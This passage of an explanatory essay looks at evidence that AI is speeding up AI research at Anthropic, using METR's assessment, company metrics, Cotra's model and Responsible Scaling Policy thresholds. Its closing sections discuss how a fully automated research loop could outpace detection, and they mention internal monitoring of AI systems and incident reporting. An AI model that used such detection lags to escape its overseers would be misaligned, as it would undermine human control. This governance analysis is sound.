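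That interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make its normal pace since then look like an acceleration.

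METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Its rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast as before and the 80% is right, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

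The public can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The details about bottlenecks were redacted, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on whether the acceleration can continue.

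Even so, this is much better evidence than a company's own announcement, because METR chose its methods and reached its own conclusions. It supports the claim that progress at Anthropic sped up more strongly than it supports any estimate of how much. It is not evidence of an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition, since a year's progress still takes six months at twice the old pace. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described early signs of such contributions.

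A paper from December 2025 found no empirical support for the intelligence explosion hypothesis. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had by then been improving at a faster rate for about two months. The paper's conclusion no longer describes the evidence, since AI has probably started to speed up its own development at one company. But nobody has yet shown that this acceleration can sustain itself.

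Outsiders would have struggled to see the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of released models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. Including unreleased models makes a lasting change look more likely. METR's result did not surprise him, but he noted that it surprised many people, including METR's own team, so some experts had missed an acceleration that others considered obvious.

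### What the companies report

AI companies also report on themselves, but each company chooses what to measure. The table combines figures on Claude's work at Anthropic, taken from the company's June 2026 essay and from Chan and colleagues.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
| Claude's success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
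| How often Claude chose a better next research step than a person had | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| Research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

The figures on research judgement are the most relevant to full automation, because people still mostly choose what to do next in research. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, then judged whose choice was better. Because the test used only moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, the 64% figure does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, but the rise from 51% suggests that its judgement is improving.

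Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. It scored the results by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

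Chan and colleagues quote more general statements from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI reports using AI in practically all parts of the company. Google reports using it, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas.

Neither statement shows whether the company's models are improving faster. AI could take part in almost every task and still be unable to do the few that delay the rest, such as the debugging tasks at OpenAI that GPT-6 fails.

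A company needs more and more research effort to maintain its rate of progress, and AI could supply much of that extra effort without making progress faster. Wide use of AI in research is therefore weak evidence that the feedback loop has started.

### From faster coding to faster progress

Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they did in 2024, but METR estimates that the company's models are improving only about twice as fast. Both figures can be right because coding is only one part of research, and research is only one source of AI progress.

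Suppose an engineer spends half of each week writing code and the other half reading, planning and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the same work takes 56% of a week, so the engineer is about 1.8 times as productive. Even if coding took no time, the engineer would be only twice as productive, assuming the mix of tasks stayed the same.

An engineer could also choose work that involves more code, which makes the gain harder to estimate. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa argued in a July 2026 post, summarised in METR's *Notes*, that under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents more than double individual researchers' productivity. One reader objected that a company might test many more ideas without finding good ones any more often. If so, much of the extra code would have little value. Anthropic says that the eightfold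 figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The next steps are to work out how research labour affects algorithms and how algorithms affect AI progress as a whole. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) takes these steps in reverse order. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so if only the algorithms improve faster, their rate of improvement has to more than double to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra also assumes that researchers and experimental compute matter equally for finding better algorithms. In this model, the rate at which algorithms improve rises with the square root of research labour, so four times as much labour only doubles it.

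The table shows the model applied in both directions, assuming that growth in training compute accounted for 40% of the old pace of progress. This assumption gives an answer within Cotra's range.

| | Starting from researchers twice as productive | Working back from AI progress twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of researchers | 2-fold | 7-fold |
| Speed of algorithmic progress | 1.4-fold | 2.7-fold |
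| Speed of AI progress overall | 1.25-fold | 2-fold |

If each researcher did twice as much work, AI progress would be only 25% faster. Doubling the speed of progress would take about seven times as much work from each researcher. Cotra thinks it would now take closer to ten times as much, because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas.

She sees some support for this estimate in the average gain of about twelvefold that Anthropic staff reported. But the number comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji reactions, and Brinsa reports that METR treated them as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey of model use in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In an experiment that METR published in July 2025, experienced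 programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower.

If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, this suggests that a shortage of compute for experiments has not yet become a hard limit. If it had, extra research labour would have achieved nothing by itself, as in the most restrictive version of Whitfill and Wu's model. The inference is tentative, because Anthropic's compute for experiments may have grown unusually fast, and the public can't see the evidence.

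Cotra draws a much stronger conclusion from the assessment, which she calls the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That condition is the weak point, because we can't tell from a year of progress at about twice the old pace whether the pace will double again or stay where it is. Her argument is a good reason to take a short timeline seriously, but not to treat it as the most likely one.

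### Acting on thresholds

A company or government can decide in advance what to do when a measurement reaches a stated level, instead of planning around a date. Such a threshold is an attempt to build the alarm that Yudkowsky thought would be missing. If people agree beforehand on what counts as a warning, they don't have to check whether anyone else is worried.

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring AI companies to report standard indicators to governments and independent auditors. Companies would report how much of their research AI produces and how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, to detect the start of an explosion. They would report how far compute, data and slow processes hold back their research, to help estimate whether an explosion is likely. Reports of how they divide spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers would help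 economists estimate r, the returns to research effort. Other indicators would cover how companies supervise the AI systems they use internally, and any incidents involving those systems.

Ord calls for companies to report their generation times. Benchmark scores could rise faster either because each new generation is a bigger improvement or because generations are getting shorter. According to his theorem, if generation times stop falling, progress can still be very fast but can't approach an asymptote. A continuing fall would therefore be a warning, and even a good index of capability might not show it.

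Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, already has a threshold for AI-accelerated research. Under the current version, in effect since July (Anthropic 2026), the threshold can be met in two ways, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The first is met if Anthropic has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is met if Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in a single year, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that speed-up, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

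Anthropic's public position changed quickly in the autumn of 2026, according to Zinner's comparison of its documents:

| Date | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|
| August | AI progress had accelerated, but by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | The company might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and the company might "imminently" meet the threshold |
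| 9 November | Its new model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself |
| 10 November | The company had met the threshold, based on expected models and its overall rate of progress |

The August figure was closer to the threshold than it appeared. METR read the private version of Anthropic's report and calculated that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra believes the company had crossed it by the time METR published its review.

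Experts with access to the data therefore couldn't agree within several months on when Anthropic crossed a line it had defined itself. This partly supports Yudkowsky. Still, the threshold led to a public statement that Anthropic might not otherwise have made, and it gave outsiders a specific claim to examine. The alarm was weak and disputed, but it was more than Yudkowsky had expected people to get.

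### Crossing the line before measuring it

The main objection to thresholds is that a company may cross one before anyone knows. Researchers develop a new method, use it to train a model and test the model, and they need several such models to establish a trend. By the time the trend is clear, the company has been using the methods behind it for months. METR published its assessment 13 months after the start of the acceleration it describes.

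How much a delay in detection matters depends on how fast the loop runs. In Chan and colleagues' example of a fully automated loop, AI progress would be twice as fast as at the start after about nine and a half months and ten times as fast after 17. If it took a year to detect the doubling, progress would already have reached ten times its starting speed before the warning came. No company has yet automated all of its research, so this isn't a forecast for Anthropic, but a delay that seems tolerable now could be far too long if research were fully automated.

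Anthropic's policy addresses the delay by allowing the company to act on what it expects as well as what it observes, but this brings back some of the difficulty of forecasting. Zinner notes that the company has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not publish them. But forecasts a few months ahead are easier to make and check than a date for superintelligence, so a threshold based on them is an improvement, especially if outsiders can score the forecasts afterwards.

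A lower threshold would give an earlier warning but also more false alarms. METR's alternative analyses ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold, so noise could easily set off an alarm at a 1.2-fold acceleration, and people might then ignore the next alarm. Tying light measures, such as extra reporting, to an early threshold and reserving more burdensome ones for stronger evidence could limit this problem.

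An alarm is also useless unless someone responds to it. Anthropic's policy describes several responses, including recording critical AI development activity and using AI to look for threats from employees and AI systems. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. When the company announced that it had met the threshold, it was still assessing the implications.

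On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company that pauses general release can still use new models in its own research, where the feedback loop runs. The pause could also make the loop harder to see from outside, because the public would have fewer new models to test. This is one reason Chan and colleagues want reporting rules to cover the AI systems that companies use internally, whether or not they release them.
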